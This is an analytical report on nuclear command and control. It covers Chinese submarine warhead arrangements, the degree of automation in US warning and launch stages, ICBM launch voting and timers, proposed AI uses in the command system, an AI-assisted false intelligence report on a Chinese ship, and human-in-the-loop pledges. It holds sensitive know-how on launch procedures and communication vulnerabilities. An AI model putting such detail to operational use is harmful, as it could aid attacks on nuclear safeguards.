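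Separate storage cannot work the same way at sea, because a submarine that leaves its warheads ashore has to give up hiding and return to port to collect them. In 2019 Cunningham could not establish whether Chinese submarines would carry armed missiles in peacetime or who would handle the warheads. US defense officials have since said that China's six Jin-class submarines make near-continuous patrols, but this does not prove that their missiles are armed.

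Chinese leaders have three main options:

| Arrangement | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads stay ashore | The crew cannot launch a nuclear weapon | The submarine cannot retaliate without returning to port |
| Warheads aboard, unlock code ashore | The crew cannot launch without the leadership | An attack that blocks the code also blocks retaliation |
| Warheads and codes aboard, with standing orders | The crew can retaliate after the leadership is dead | The crew could launch without a current order |

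The United States chose the second arrangement in the 1990s, and Britain uses the third. The second fits China's habits best, but it depends heavily on the radio links. Cunningham cites a Chinese specialist who believes that the missile submarines rely on two super-low-frequency transmitters, in Shaanxi and Henan. These use the same band as the old US transmitters in Wisconsin and Michigan, so they can reach a submarine well below the surface but are too slow to send a full launch order.

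The transmitters are large, fixed and probably shared with China's attack submarines. In a conventional war, US forces might destroy them to hinder the attack submarines, and Chinese leaders could reasonably fear that the real target was their nuclear deterrent. Chinese publications discuss airborne relays and satellites as additional links. An officer can't carry an order by hand to a submarine at sea, as one can on land, so if the links failed, the crew would lose contact with its commanders. That risk could lead Chinese leaders to pre-delegate launch authority, which they appear to have avoided doing on land.

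Patrolling close to the Chinese coast reduces the problem. The navy can protect the submarines there, and relay aircraft can reach them more easily. But staying near the coast also gives US forces a smaller area to search.

### What "automated command" means in Chinese writing

Chinese military texts have discussed automated command for decades. A 2012 encyclopedia of the missile force treats "military command automation system" as another name for a command, control, communications and intelligence system, which it describes as people, equipment and software working together. In this usage, "automated" largely means computerized and does not imply that a machine makes decisions.

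The missile force began work on its system after 1973. Its engineers first had to deal with unreliable computers and the difficulty of typing Chinese characters. During a test launch in October 1985, a Chinese-character microcomputer transmitted a commander's spoken instructions to the units. The force extended the system to all its units around 1998 and later adapted it for road-mobile missiles.

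The system transmits orders and combines intelligence. Commanders can use it to consult maps and weather data and to watch launch preparations from a distance by live video. Reports from 2014 describe brigade headquarters with four computer networks, one of them reserved for command and kept separate from the internet. This separation makes intrusion harder, but anyone who brings in outside software or data could still introduce a fault. According to Cunningham, Chinese analysts worry about cyberattacks on nuclear command.

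The system strengthens central control because a general in Beijing can see what a launch unit is doing and give it orders directly. A leadership that distrusts delegation has good reason to want this, but a mistaken order from Beijing would also reach the unit quickly.

There is less evidence about AI in China's nuclear command. Kania (2019), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, examined how the Chinese military might use AI, cloud computing, fifth-generation mobile networks and quantum communications in nuclear command. The likely uses were early warning, decision support, targeting and secure communications. She relied on research and early indications, which show what interested the military in 2019 but do not establish that any nuclear unit uses AI. In 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

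### No first use and the reasons for the build-up

The Department of War estimated that China had a little over 600 nuclear warheads at the end of 2024, up from the low 200s in 2020. Production had slowed, but the department still expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

Chinese strategists disagree about whether launching on warning is compatible with no first use. Those who think it is can argue that the enemy has started the nuclear war by firing, so a launch before impact is still retaliation. But if the warning is false, China will have used nuclear weapons first, whatever its leaders believed.

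China may be building up its arsenal to make retaliation certain. Chinese analysts have long feared that a US first strike could destroy most of a small arsenal and that missile defenses could intercept the rest. Even empty silos would help, because an attacker who could not tell which were loaded would have to target them all. Outside analysts count about 320 silos in the three fields, so aiming two warheads at each would take 640. Warning satellites also fit this explanation, because they are most useful to a country that expects to fire second.

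The Department of War believes that China is probably seeking weapons with yields below ten kilotons, which it could use for limited strikes on military targets and to help control escalation. The DF-26 and the H-6N's missile are accurate enough to deliver such weapons. China has not confirmed the department's claims. When reporters asked about them in December 2025, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian did not address the details and accused Washington of seeking a "pretext" to upgrade its own forces, according to The Edge Singapore.

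The two readings are compatible. A force that is sure to survive a US first strike would deter one, and it would also make American nuclear threats less credible in a conventional war over Taiwan, whatever Chinese leaders intended. Low-yield weapons are harder to explain as purely retaliatory, since a country that only wanted to guarantee a devastating reply would have little need for them. But they could be meant for answering a limited nuclear attack in kind, and the Department of War describes their purpose as "limited nuclear counterstrikes".

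## Which functions are automated today

In the US nuclear command system, machines collect most of the warning data and carry out most of the steps that follow a launch order. People assess the attack, choose the response and turn the keys. Russia and China probably divide the work in a broadly similar way, but there is much less evidence about them.

### Automation, autonomy and machine learning

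The FAA's *Automation* (2003), design guidance from the US aviation authority, defines automation as "the independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system" where a human formerly did the work. A strict reading excludes warning satellites, because people never watched for missile plumes from orbit. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, uses a wider definition that also covers work a person could conceivably do. Under this definition, software that detects a plume in an infrared image counts as automation, since an analyst could examine the image instead.

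Autonomy is a machine's freedom to choose its own course of action, especially in circumstances its designers did not specify. A Minuteman missile is highly automated, since it flies to its target without human help, but it has very little autonomy because it cannot choose the target or call off the attack.

The danger of automating a step depends more on what the step can set off than on how sophisticated the software is. A simple timer could launch a missile, while a machine learning program, which derives its rules from examples instead of having engineers write each one, might only label hot spots for an analyst.

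No public source establishes that machine learning now performs any of the main US command functions. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now, though work continues in areas such as cybersecurity for the command system. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that AI integration has begun. They infer this partly from AI companies' work with the nuclear weapons laboratories, which is weak evidence because the laboratories do not run the command system.

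### Rating each stage separately

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do nearly all the work at one stage and almost none at the next, so they rate automation separately for each stage.

A ten-level scale describes how far the choice of action is automated. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer lists all the alternatives at level 2, narrows the list at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it acts on its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. From level 7 it acts first and tells the person less and less, until at level 10 it ignores the person.

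The table applies the four stages to the US system, using ICBMs for the last two rows. The ratings are approximate because the government doesn't publish any.

| Function | Stage and degree of automation | What machines do | What people do | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a plume | Gathering: high | Watch constantly and pick likely plumes out of the clutter | Set thresholds and examine doubtful signals | Good |
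| Forming a track | Analyzing: high | Join separate detections into one path | Rule out satellites and debris | Good |
| Predicting impact | Analyzing: high | Calculate the impact area and keep updating it | Judge whether the missile is a threat | Good on the method; real error rates are secret |
| Issuing an alert | Choosing: partial | Flag events that pass a threshold and send on the data | Validate the report and state their confidence | Fair; the fullest source dates from 2011 |
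| Assessing the attack | Analyzing: partial | Combine and display reports from different sensors | Decide whether North America is under attack | Good on who decides, weak on the software |
| Convening the conference | Choosing: low | Connect the calls | Decide whom to call and when | Fair; mostly former officials |
| Calculating a plan | Analyzing: high; choosing: partial | Assign weapons, estimate damage and check timing | Set the aims, then change and approve the plan | Fair; mostly contracts and budgets |
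| Choosing an option | Choosing: low | Possibly display options and their consequences | The president decides | Good on authority, weak on the software |
| Formatting and routing the order | Carrying out: partial | Help compose the message and send it over several links | Confirm the president's identity and supply the content | Weak on how much is automatic |
| Authenticating the order | Analyzing: partial | Sort incoming copies; keep missiles locked without the right code | Two officers check the codes | Good; published safety rules |
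| Launching | Carrying out: high | Count votes, open the silo, fire and steer the missile | Turn keys, or block another crew's vote | Good; published safety rules |

### How firm the evidence is

The evidence is strongest for the first rows. Agahi describes the detection and tracking of missiles as "semi-automated", with human operators interpreting the results. Analysis begins at the sensor site. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Upgraded Early Warning Radars*, the radars both warn of an attack and supply data that characterize it. A timeline from Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, shows the same division of work between people and machines later in the flight, when warning teams confirm that an attack is under way while computers update the predicted targets.

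Less is known about the software in the middle of the process. Saltini and colleagues list four kinds, which assess threats, automatically report the readiness of the forces, present leaders with options and consequences, and compose the launch message after a person has decided. They acknowledge that they had to infer part of their account because of secrecy. For the software that presents options, they refer readers to a Pentagon group concerned with physical security, from which readers can learn little about what a president would see in a decision conference.

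The readiness reports have better support, at least for ICBMs. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, a detailed account on an enthusiast's website, explains that a computer in each launch control center queries its missiles in turn, and that the crew can see the status of all 50 missiles in the squadron on one screen. An April instruction from Air Force Global Strike Command (2026) also names separate programs for targeting, flight, ground operations and the crew's console. This confirms that software runs throughout the ICBM system, but not how well it works. The military regularly tests launches by simulated electronic command and from aircraft, but Hayes notes that the performance figures are classified.

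REACT, the crews' console since the 1990s, automates message handling but leaves the officers to decide whether an order is genuine. Crews used to leave their seats to collect printed messages from several racks of equipment. The console now receives the messages over three channels, removes duplicates and displays the result. Nuclear Companion writes that this happens after "authentication", but the computer most likely checks only that a message has arrived intact, because Air Force safety rules require both officers to authenticate an order before they start a launch command.

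A machine check replaced the constant watch that Minuteman launch officers kept on each other. Until 1977, a crew had everything it needed to unlock its missiles. That year the Air Force installed panels that require a code from outside, which arrives in the launch order. According to the official history of Strategic Air Command, quoted in Blair (2015), the command wanted to let one officer sleep on duty, and a sleeping officer could not watch the other. One may still sleep under the current rules, but both must be awake if, for example, the container holding the authentication codes is unlocked.

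After the crews vote to launch, machines do nearly everything. The National Park Service, which runs a museum at a former Minuteman site, describes gas generators blowing open 80-ton silo doors once a second vote arrived. To cast a vote, a crew's two officers must turn a key and three other switches at the same time, which takes four hands, according to Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*.

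### An alert that a person only confirms

If a computer raises an alert and an officer only has to approve it before it goes further, the process is at level 5 on the scale, whether the officer studies the data for five minutes or presses a button after two seconds. The scale shows who has the final say but not whether that person has any real chance to disagree.

To do more than repeat the computer's conclusion, an officer needs other evidence and enough time to use it. The radar crews at Beale had only 60 seconds. Stanislav Petrov, who rejected the false Soviet alarm of 1983, also had satellite images as evidence. Designers later took these images away from operators, which would not have changed the formal level of automation.

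The number of alerts that officers reject is a better guide to how much checking people do. Many of the detections behind the thousands of routine US conferences in 1979 and 1980 were real launches that threatened nobody. But so few went on to senior commanders that people were clearly screening them. Without comparable recent figures, outsiders can't tell how much checking still happens.

The US system probably requires detection by two independent kinds of sensor only to confirm an attack, because in Blair's timeline the first alert rests on satellites alone. Saltini and colleagues write that even an alert requires both kinds, which would give the person confirming it much firmer evidence than one sensor's report.

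### A display that omits what the software rejected

Warning software discards far more data than it displays, including duplicate reports and signals from sunlit clouds and fires. A crew can examine and dismiss a false alarm that appears on the screen, but it cannot review a real missile that the software has wrongly rejected, because the missile is never displayed.

Under the four-stage scheme, the analysis here would count as highly automated and the decision as manual. Both ratings are correct, but together they overstate the human role. An officer who decides "no threat" because the screen is empty adds almost nothing to the software's analysis. People chose the threshold earlier, but without knowing about this missile.

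REACT creates a similar problem at the other end of the process. If its software misclassified a cancellation as a duplicate of the original order, it could remove the cancellation. Nothing public suggests that this has happened, and designers presumably guard against it. But the officers could not catch the error from the screen, even by carefully authenticating the messages shown there.

Moving analysis into space could make omissions harder to find. Ground crews will be able to check for them only if the new low-orbit satellites send down their images, or a record of what they rejected, along with the finished tracks. Even a running count of rejections would help, since a sudden rise could indicate a fault.

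### A launch vote that succeeds unless another crew blocks it

A squadron's missiles normally launch when two crews vote to launch them, but one vote also appears to be enough if the other crews do nothing for long enough. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) set a minimum of 30 minutes for a "one-vote timer", to give other crews time to notice a lone launch command and block it. This implies that the missiles would launch when the timer ran out. The arrangement dates back to at least 1996, when the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* set the same 30-minute minimum for most missiles and a six-hour minimum for one version of Minuteman.

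An officer Wiese quotes says, "One crew can't launch by themselves." That is true of a prompt launch, and a lone crew would also need the unlock code from a genuine order. The timer is probably meant to let the last surviving crew in a squadron carry out such an order.

Under the invented figures used earlier for launch voting, there is an 81 percent chance that at least two of a squadron's five crews can vote and a 16 percent chance that exactly one can. The timer allows a launch in the single-crew case too, which raises the total chance of a launch to 97 percent. In that case, however, the missiles leave at least half an hour late, when most of the attacking warheads would already have landed.

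If one crew votes by mistake in peacetime, the other four can stop it. If each has a 10 percent chance of failing to do so, and the failures are independent, all four would fail once in 10,000 times. This protection disappears if the other crews are dead or cut off. The safety rules therefore require a team to lock a missile by hand if one center can send it a launch command that no other center can monitor and block.

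The timer resembles level 6 on the ten-level scale, where the machine acts unless someone objects, except that one crew, not the machine, has chosen to launch. The timer determines what happens if the other crews stay silent. The scale compares people with machines, so it has no good way to describe a disagreement between two groups of people. It also covers little about defaults, such as a bomber crew turning back if it hears nothing, or missiles launching if the other crews stay silent after a lone vote.

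Crews can also outvote an objector. According to Wiese, several launch centers together can override one that tries to block an authorized launch.

Minuteman crews must answer a prompt every six hours, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*. If nobody answers within ten minutes, a timer opens the silos to commands from aircraft, but the missiles do not launch unless they receive one. Current safety rules forbid crews to let the timer run out without authorization.

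### Russia and China

Russia's warning system may be more automated than the American one at the alert stage, because it grades threats and may send the most serious alarms to higher levels automatically. The difference could be smaller than this suggests, since NORAD's computers also sent out the false warning of 1979 automatically. In both countries, people then had to judge what the data meant.

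Russian designers have gone further than American ones in automating the launch. Their newest command equipment is meant to send orders straight to the launchers, and Perimeter, the most automated system known, can launch silo missiles without their crews. The US airborne system also bypasses the underground crews, but officers on the aircraft send each command. There is no good public evidence on how Russian planning software assigns weapons, whether Russian leaders' terminals rank options for them, or whether a lone Russian crew's command could take effect after a delay.

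The evidence is enough to rate only a few functions in China's system. The reported speed of its satellite alerts would require much automatic detection and analysis, and computer networks carry orders to its missile force. Public sources do not show whether an officer must validate an alert before it reaches the leadership, how software helps to choose targets, or what a missile checks before it launches. Saltini and colleagues describe China's system as simpler than the American one and easier to equip with new technology, but this does not show how much China has already automated.

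## Where new software and AI could be added

US officials want to use AI in nuclear command but have not said publicly how far it should go. In March 2025 Cotton told the Senate that STRATCOM would use it "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also said that STRATCOM needed more data scientists and had more work to do before the nuclear systems could adopt AI. Salem (2026) reported in *STRATCOM* that in August 2026 Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, described the Pentagon as modernizing NC3 while it integrated AI and autonomous systems. Correll was talking about the military as a whole, so his remark does not establish that AI has entered NC3. Hays writes that the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI at the system's critical decision points.

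The table lists six possible uses. The last column gives their public status in late 2026, though secret programs may be further along.

| Use | Input | Output | Who acts on it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining sensor data | Infrared and radar detections, intelligence | One track, with a judgement of what the object is | Warning crews, then NORAD | Tested for missile defense; under study for warning |
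| Watching for intrusion | Network traffic, logins, equipment logs | Alerts about unusual activity | Cyber defense staff | Monitoring pilot under way in 2025; its use of AI is unclear |
| Rerouting messages | Condition of each link | A new path for the message | The network, within limits that operators set | Proposed; related military research |
| Predicting equipment failure | Sensor readings, repair records | A list of parts likely to fail | Maintenance crews | Proposed |
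| Summarizing intelligence | Reports, intercepts, images | A short written assessment | Analysts, commanders, advisers | In use elsewhere in the military |
| Building or comparing plans | Targets, available weapons, limits | Draft options and their likely results | Planners, then advisers | Ordinary software in use; AI proposed |

### Who manages the modernization

STRATCOM's commander sets the requirements for NC3, but the military services buy most of the equipment. A council of senior officers must validate the requirements, and the Pentagon's acquisition office shares responsibility for modernization. By March 2025, STRATCOM had published three validated requirements documents within a year and expected to publish six more by the end of September. Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, also wrote a plan for developing new NC3 technology. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) heard that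 Correll, the nominee to succeed him, would need to continue it.

Hays thinks too many organizations still share the work. An AI program that combined data from several services would involve more than one of these organizations, so officials would have to decide who tests the whole program and who is responsible for its mistakes.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that command, communications and early-warning systems would cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034, about a sixth of the $946 billion it projected for all US nuclear forces (cited in Congressional Research Service, 2025). The $154 billion includes both running old systems and buying new ones, so it is not a measure of spending on AI.

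### Why this is harder than ordinary military software

Engineers can train a program to recognize rocket plumes, because sensors have recorded many missile tests, space launches and wartime firings. But nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so they have no real examples of how hundreds of ICBMs launched together would look, or of how a government behaves just before it launches them.

Simulations can fill the gap, but the program learns the assumptions of the people who wrote them. If they assumed that Russia would fire from all its missile fields within a few minutes, the program might rate a slower attack as unlikely. It might also mistake a simulation for a real attack. Software trained on similar exercises would probably rate the exercise data that caused the false alarm of November 1979 as a likely attack.

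Rare events are also hard to test for. If false alarms occur at random at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of having none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). Testers who want 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *r* therefore need about 3/*r* years without a false alarm. To show that a program would wrongly report a massive attack less than once in ten years on average, they would need about 30 years without such a report. Replaying old sensor recordings would be much faster, but they contain no data from new satellites or on new missiles.

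Adversaries keep changing their missiles. A new missile's engine may burn for less time or produce a dimmer plume, and a program that identifies missiles could mislabel it with high confidence. Engineers can retrain the program once they have data on the new missile, but the retrained version may make different mistakes, so they have to repeat all the testing.

Machine learning fits badly with certification, which works best for a closed system with fixed software and known connections. Once such a system has passed its tests, managers control any changes to it. A large machine learning program has millions or billions of numerical settings, and nobody can tell what it will do by reviewing them one by one. Managers could freeze the settings, which would make the program easier to certify but leave it out of date. Or they could update it regularly and rely on a version with a short track record.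 Hays points to Assured Autonomy, a program at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that aims to certify how AI behaves in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. He considers this a prerequisite for trusting AI in such high-stakes systems.

### Sensor data

The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to tell missile paths apart in cluttered data, and the Space Force has explored using it to separate real threats from debris and solar reflections. Hays argues that clearer warning data could leave time for a longer conference with more people.

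Software could save little time in an ICBM attack. Blair estimates that crews give their first assessment three minutes after satellites detect the launch. Software that did all their work instantly would add those three minutes to the president's seven. It could not make radar confirmation come sooner, because the radar cannot detect the missile until it rises above the horizon.

The larger benefit may be catching signals that present software misses. A better program might link several weak signals from different satellites to the same missile instead of discarding them one by one.

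The main objection to combining the data is that the two kinds of sensor might no longer provide independent evidence. If one program turns infrared and radar data into a single confidence score, a fault in that program affects both. As in the earlier example of a shared fault, most double alarms could then be false. Engineers could instead run separate software for each kind of sensor and let staff compare the results. This would make faint signals somewhat harder to find but preserve the most important check, which is independent confirmation by a second kind of sensor.

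Faster processing can also shorten the time people take to think. Hays compares this danger to the case of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with an automated combat system, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

### Networks and equipment

Congress directed STRATCOM to run the Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, which is meant to monitor NC3 networks across many sites and kinds of equipment. Cotton linked this work to AI but did not specify what the AI would do. Speaking of military networks in general, Katherine Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, argues that the military can no longer let an operator spend hours or days working out what an alert means.

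The volume of data supports her argument. If a network records ten million events a day and the monitoring software wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff would have 10,000 false alerts to examine each day. At ten minutes per alert, that would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. A program that sorted the alerts well could save most of that labor.

Letting the program respond on its own is riskier. It might disconnect a computer that was behaving strangely because it was relaying an emergency message. An attacker who understood the program could deliberately provoke it into cutting the link. It would be safer to automate the alerts but require a person to approve disconnecting anything that carries warnings or orders.

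The case for automating rerouting is stronger, since a damaged network may change faster than operators can follow. But ordinary internet equipment has used fixed rules to send traffic around broken links for decades, so AI would have to outperform those rules. It might do so against a jammer who keeps changing tactics. Hays warns that automatic rerouting could accidentally leave key decision-makers out of the network, which would in effect shift authority to whoever remained connected. Designers could reduce this risk by giving the software a fixed list of people the network must reach and letting it choose only the path.

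Predicting equipment failures is the easiest use to defend. Hays rates it as low risk, and a mistake usually means replacing a good part or missing a bad one. Crews lose little by trying it if they keep their scheduled inspections. The benefit may be limited, though, because the fleets of command aircraft are small and would give a program few past failures to learn from, especially for equipment that no other aircraft carries. Managers would also have to protect the results, because a list of antennas about to fail would be very useful to an enemy.

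### Plans and forecasts

Planners already use software to assign weapons to targets. AI might find better assignments or find them faster, and planners could check the results with separate software that recalculates the timing and expected damage. If staff can verify an assignment, it doesn't matter much how the program produced it. AI might save the most time in searching images for mobile launchers, since the calculations for a small strike are already short.

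The target data also has to be correct, and checking the timing of a planned strike would not expose errors in it. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that outdated data was the likely cause of a US strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. The military's Maven Smart System helped coordinate that day's strikes, though its exact role in this one is still in question. Its maker, Palantir, has since changed the system to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

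Hays also describes tools that would simulate an adversary's reactions and point out options that advisers had overlooked. These could help in a crisis lasting days, when advisers have time to question the results. But nobody can check a forecast of how Russia's leaders would respond to a nuclear strike, because there is no comparable case. If a screen showed a 79 percent damage expectancy beside a 70 percent chance that Russia would stop fighting, the two figures would look equally reliable, even though the first rests on missile tests and the second mostly on the designers' assumptions.

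For the same reason, the order in which software lists the options could matter a great deal in a one-minute briefing. Hays rates AI-assisted targeting as medium risk, and AI crisis advice as high risk if leaders under time pressure treat it as authoritative. The evidence supports using AI to prepare plans much more than using it to recommend one during an attack.

### Intelligence summaries and the Chinese ship

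In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN revealed in September that the report was false, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the sequence:

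1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.
4. The military sent up aircraft, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship.
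5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and stopped the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, repeats CNN's findings without independently confirming them. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is that person's opinion of what a boarding would have led to. None of these accounts connects the report to the nuclear command system.

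The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. According to Schuler, the familiar format apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to question their sources, but that with AI "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see where the data came from.

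Summaries could still be valuable in nuclear command, because a program that read thousands of reports might find the one notice that explained a suspicious launch, as Norway's notice would have done in 1995. To be safe to use, the summaries would have to link each claim to its source and keep any doubts the author expressed. Staff would also need time to open the sources. In the ship case, officials corrected the error when the aircraft were already in the air. A president considering a launch under attack would have only minutes, so summaries written and checked before a crisis would be safer than new ones written during the call.

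Schuler reports that military and intelligence organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output. Pressure to adopt AI is strong, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force.

### How uncertified data can reach a nuclear decision

Certification applies to equipment, but the people in a decision conference also have information from other sources. An officer might see a track from an uncertified low-orbit satellite on a missile-defense display and mention it to the warning staff by phone. The staff's formal report would still rest on certified sensors, but the call might persuade them to report high confidence instead of medium.

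New software and AI could also influence nuclear decisions through shared data networks. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control is a Pentagon effort to connect sensors, command posts and weapons across all the services, with AI helping to combine the data. It is meant for conventional war, and Hays notes that the Air Force's contribution, the Advanced Battle Management System, is not formally part of nuclear operations. But regional commanders who use such networks may also join the president's call, and their view of the enemy would reflect the information they got from the network.

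The same false information could also arrive twice. Suppose a faulty satellite track appears on a shared network and a chatbot also includes it in an intelligence summary. If one commander reads the summary and another sees the track, the two reports seem to confirm each other. The warning system's software deletes duplicate satellite reports, but it could not detect a duplicate that a chatbot had reworded.

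An adversary could plant false information. Correll has warned that states are investing in deepfakes and AI-assisted influence campaigns to constrain political decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. A chatbot that mixes public and classified information, as the one in the ship case did, could include such material in a classified report.

Excluding all uncertified data could leave the department unable to follow a glide vehicle for most of its flight, because the new low-orbit satellites may be the only sensors that can. The department could instead label the origin of each piece of data on every display and decide in advance how staff may use it. For example, staff might be allowed to use an uncertified track to alert a radar crew or wake an adviser, but not as the second sensor's confirmation of an attack.

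## Where people are kept in the process on purpose

The United States reserves four steps for people: assessing a reported attack, deciding how to respond, authenticating the order and carrying it out. Software could do parts of all four, but officials keep people in these steps so that someone is accountable for the use of nuclear weapons, the assessment can draw on context that sensors do not record, and no single fault or disloyal person can cause a launch.

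### Why each step has a person

Judging whether a warning of attack is real depends heavily on context. An officer can ask why an enemy would start a nuclear war with four missiles, or phone a sensor crew whose report looks odd. Software could weigh some of the same information, but an officer with separate evidence can also catch a fault in the software.

**The decision** to use nuclear weapons is left to a person mainly for accountability. In its questions to Correll before his confirmation, the Senate Armed Services Committee gave two reasons for leaving it to the president alone: civilian control of the military and a timely response. The need for speed is a reason to have one decision-maker instead of several, but not to choose a person over a machine, which would be faster. Civilian control is the better reason for a human decision because a president, unlike a computer, can be held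 responsible. Voters chose the president, and Congress can remove him or her.

**Authentication and launch** have human steps mainly for security. Launch crews know almost nothing about the attack, so they can't judge whether the response is wise. Two officers check the codes and turn the keys so that neither can act alone. A disloyal officer can affect only one crew, but one coding error or disloyal programmer could affect every launch center if they all ran the same program. This is a reason to have people check the codes, even though a computer might do it more reliably than a tired officer.

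Officers who assess an attack are useful because they may disagree with the computer, while launch crews are supposed to follow the procedure exactly. A general promise to keep a human "in the loop" does not distinguish between these jobs, and an assessor who approved whatever appeared on the screen would satisfy it.

### What US policy requires

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The promise covers warning and assessment before a decision, as well as sending the order and launching the weapons afterward. The administration did not list which actions are critical. Software already picks missile plumes out of infrared images, so officials either do not count this step as critical or think it is enough for a person to review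 the result.

The phrase "human in the loop" is also imprecise. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) cites a 2012 Pentagon definition that requires a human operator to select and authorize specific targets. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. These definitions suit a weapon that is about to fire, but not a program that summarizes intelligence for the president. In nuclear command, the person in the loop has historically checked the system's information, dealt with technical problems and made the launch decision, according to the association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*.

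Congress declared in section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025 that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the validation of messages from command authorities and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". On authentication, this is stronger than the promise in the 2022 review, which did not mention authentication separately. But the section's title begins "Sense of Congress", as the Emerging Technology Observatory records, and "should not" is weaker than a ban. The section also leaves room for AI in assessment. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, describes it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications. The Congressional Research Service's January 2026 update of its NC3 summary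 cited no later law on the subject.

The Trump administration has kept the policy. In a May 2026 report for the review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), it promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The report drops the words "all actions critical to" from the earlier wording. The new version could be broader, because it is no longer limited to critical actions, or weaker, because one person somewhere in the process might satisfy it. The change may also be just an abbreviation.

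STRATCOM's commanders have described the human role differently. *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (March 2025) repeated the 2022 promise almost word for word and added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority and accountability. Correll has since said that AI will help humans make key decisions but will not replace them, according to GovCIO Media.

| Source | Assessing the attack | Deciding | Authenticating the order | Carrying it out |
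|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 review and Cotton | A person for each "critical" action | The president | A person, if the action is "critical" | A person for each "critical" action |
| Section 1638 | Not mentioned | The president | AI should not compromise it | "Positive human actions" |
| May 2026 US report | A person for "informing" | The president | Presumably part of "executing" | A person for "executing" |
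| Correll | AI may help; no human role specified | People make the key decisions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Correll's wording is the narrowest. It would allow a program to assess the attack and rank the responses, as long as a person made the final choice. It also does not cover launch crews, who carry out decisions but do not make them. However, his remark is not formal policy, and the administration's May report is better evidence of what the government has promised.

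The difference matters because STRATCOM already uses AI to interpret data. Correll told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). STRATCOM has several missions, so his statement does not show that AI helps to assess attacks. But if an AI assessment of an attack reached a decision conference, the 2022 promise would seem to require a person to check it, while Correll's wording would not.

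### What other governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that military AI called for prudence. Their statement doesn't cover the warning before the decision or the launch after it, and it includes no way to verify compliance. In August 2022, Britain and France joined the United States in promising to maintain human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Britain had also pledged that June to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. But it opposes writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal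 definition.

### The argument for automatic retaliation

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States should build an AI system that could detect an attack and direct a response chosen in advance. They worried that faster and stealthier weapons would leave the president too little time to act.

A missile from a nearby submarine could plausibly arrive before the president can decide, but the president's only reasons to hurry would be to save the ICBMs or to act before being killed.

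The argument also assumes that killing the president could prevent retaliation. US submarine and ICBM crews need a code from outside, so they might be unable to retaliate if no successor or commander could send one. But the United States could reduce that risk with better succession arrangements, more command aircraft or pre-delegation, all of which leave the decision with a person. Even Perimeter, the usual model for a dead hand, most likely had a duty crew.

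An automatic system would then have to make retaliation more certain. It could issue an order if the decision-makers were dead, but the order would still have to travel over the thin line, and the system could not replace destroyed transmitters. If crews still had to turn the keys, they would have to trust a message that no leader had approved. Removing the crews would solve that problem but would conflict with the policy in section 1638.

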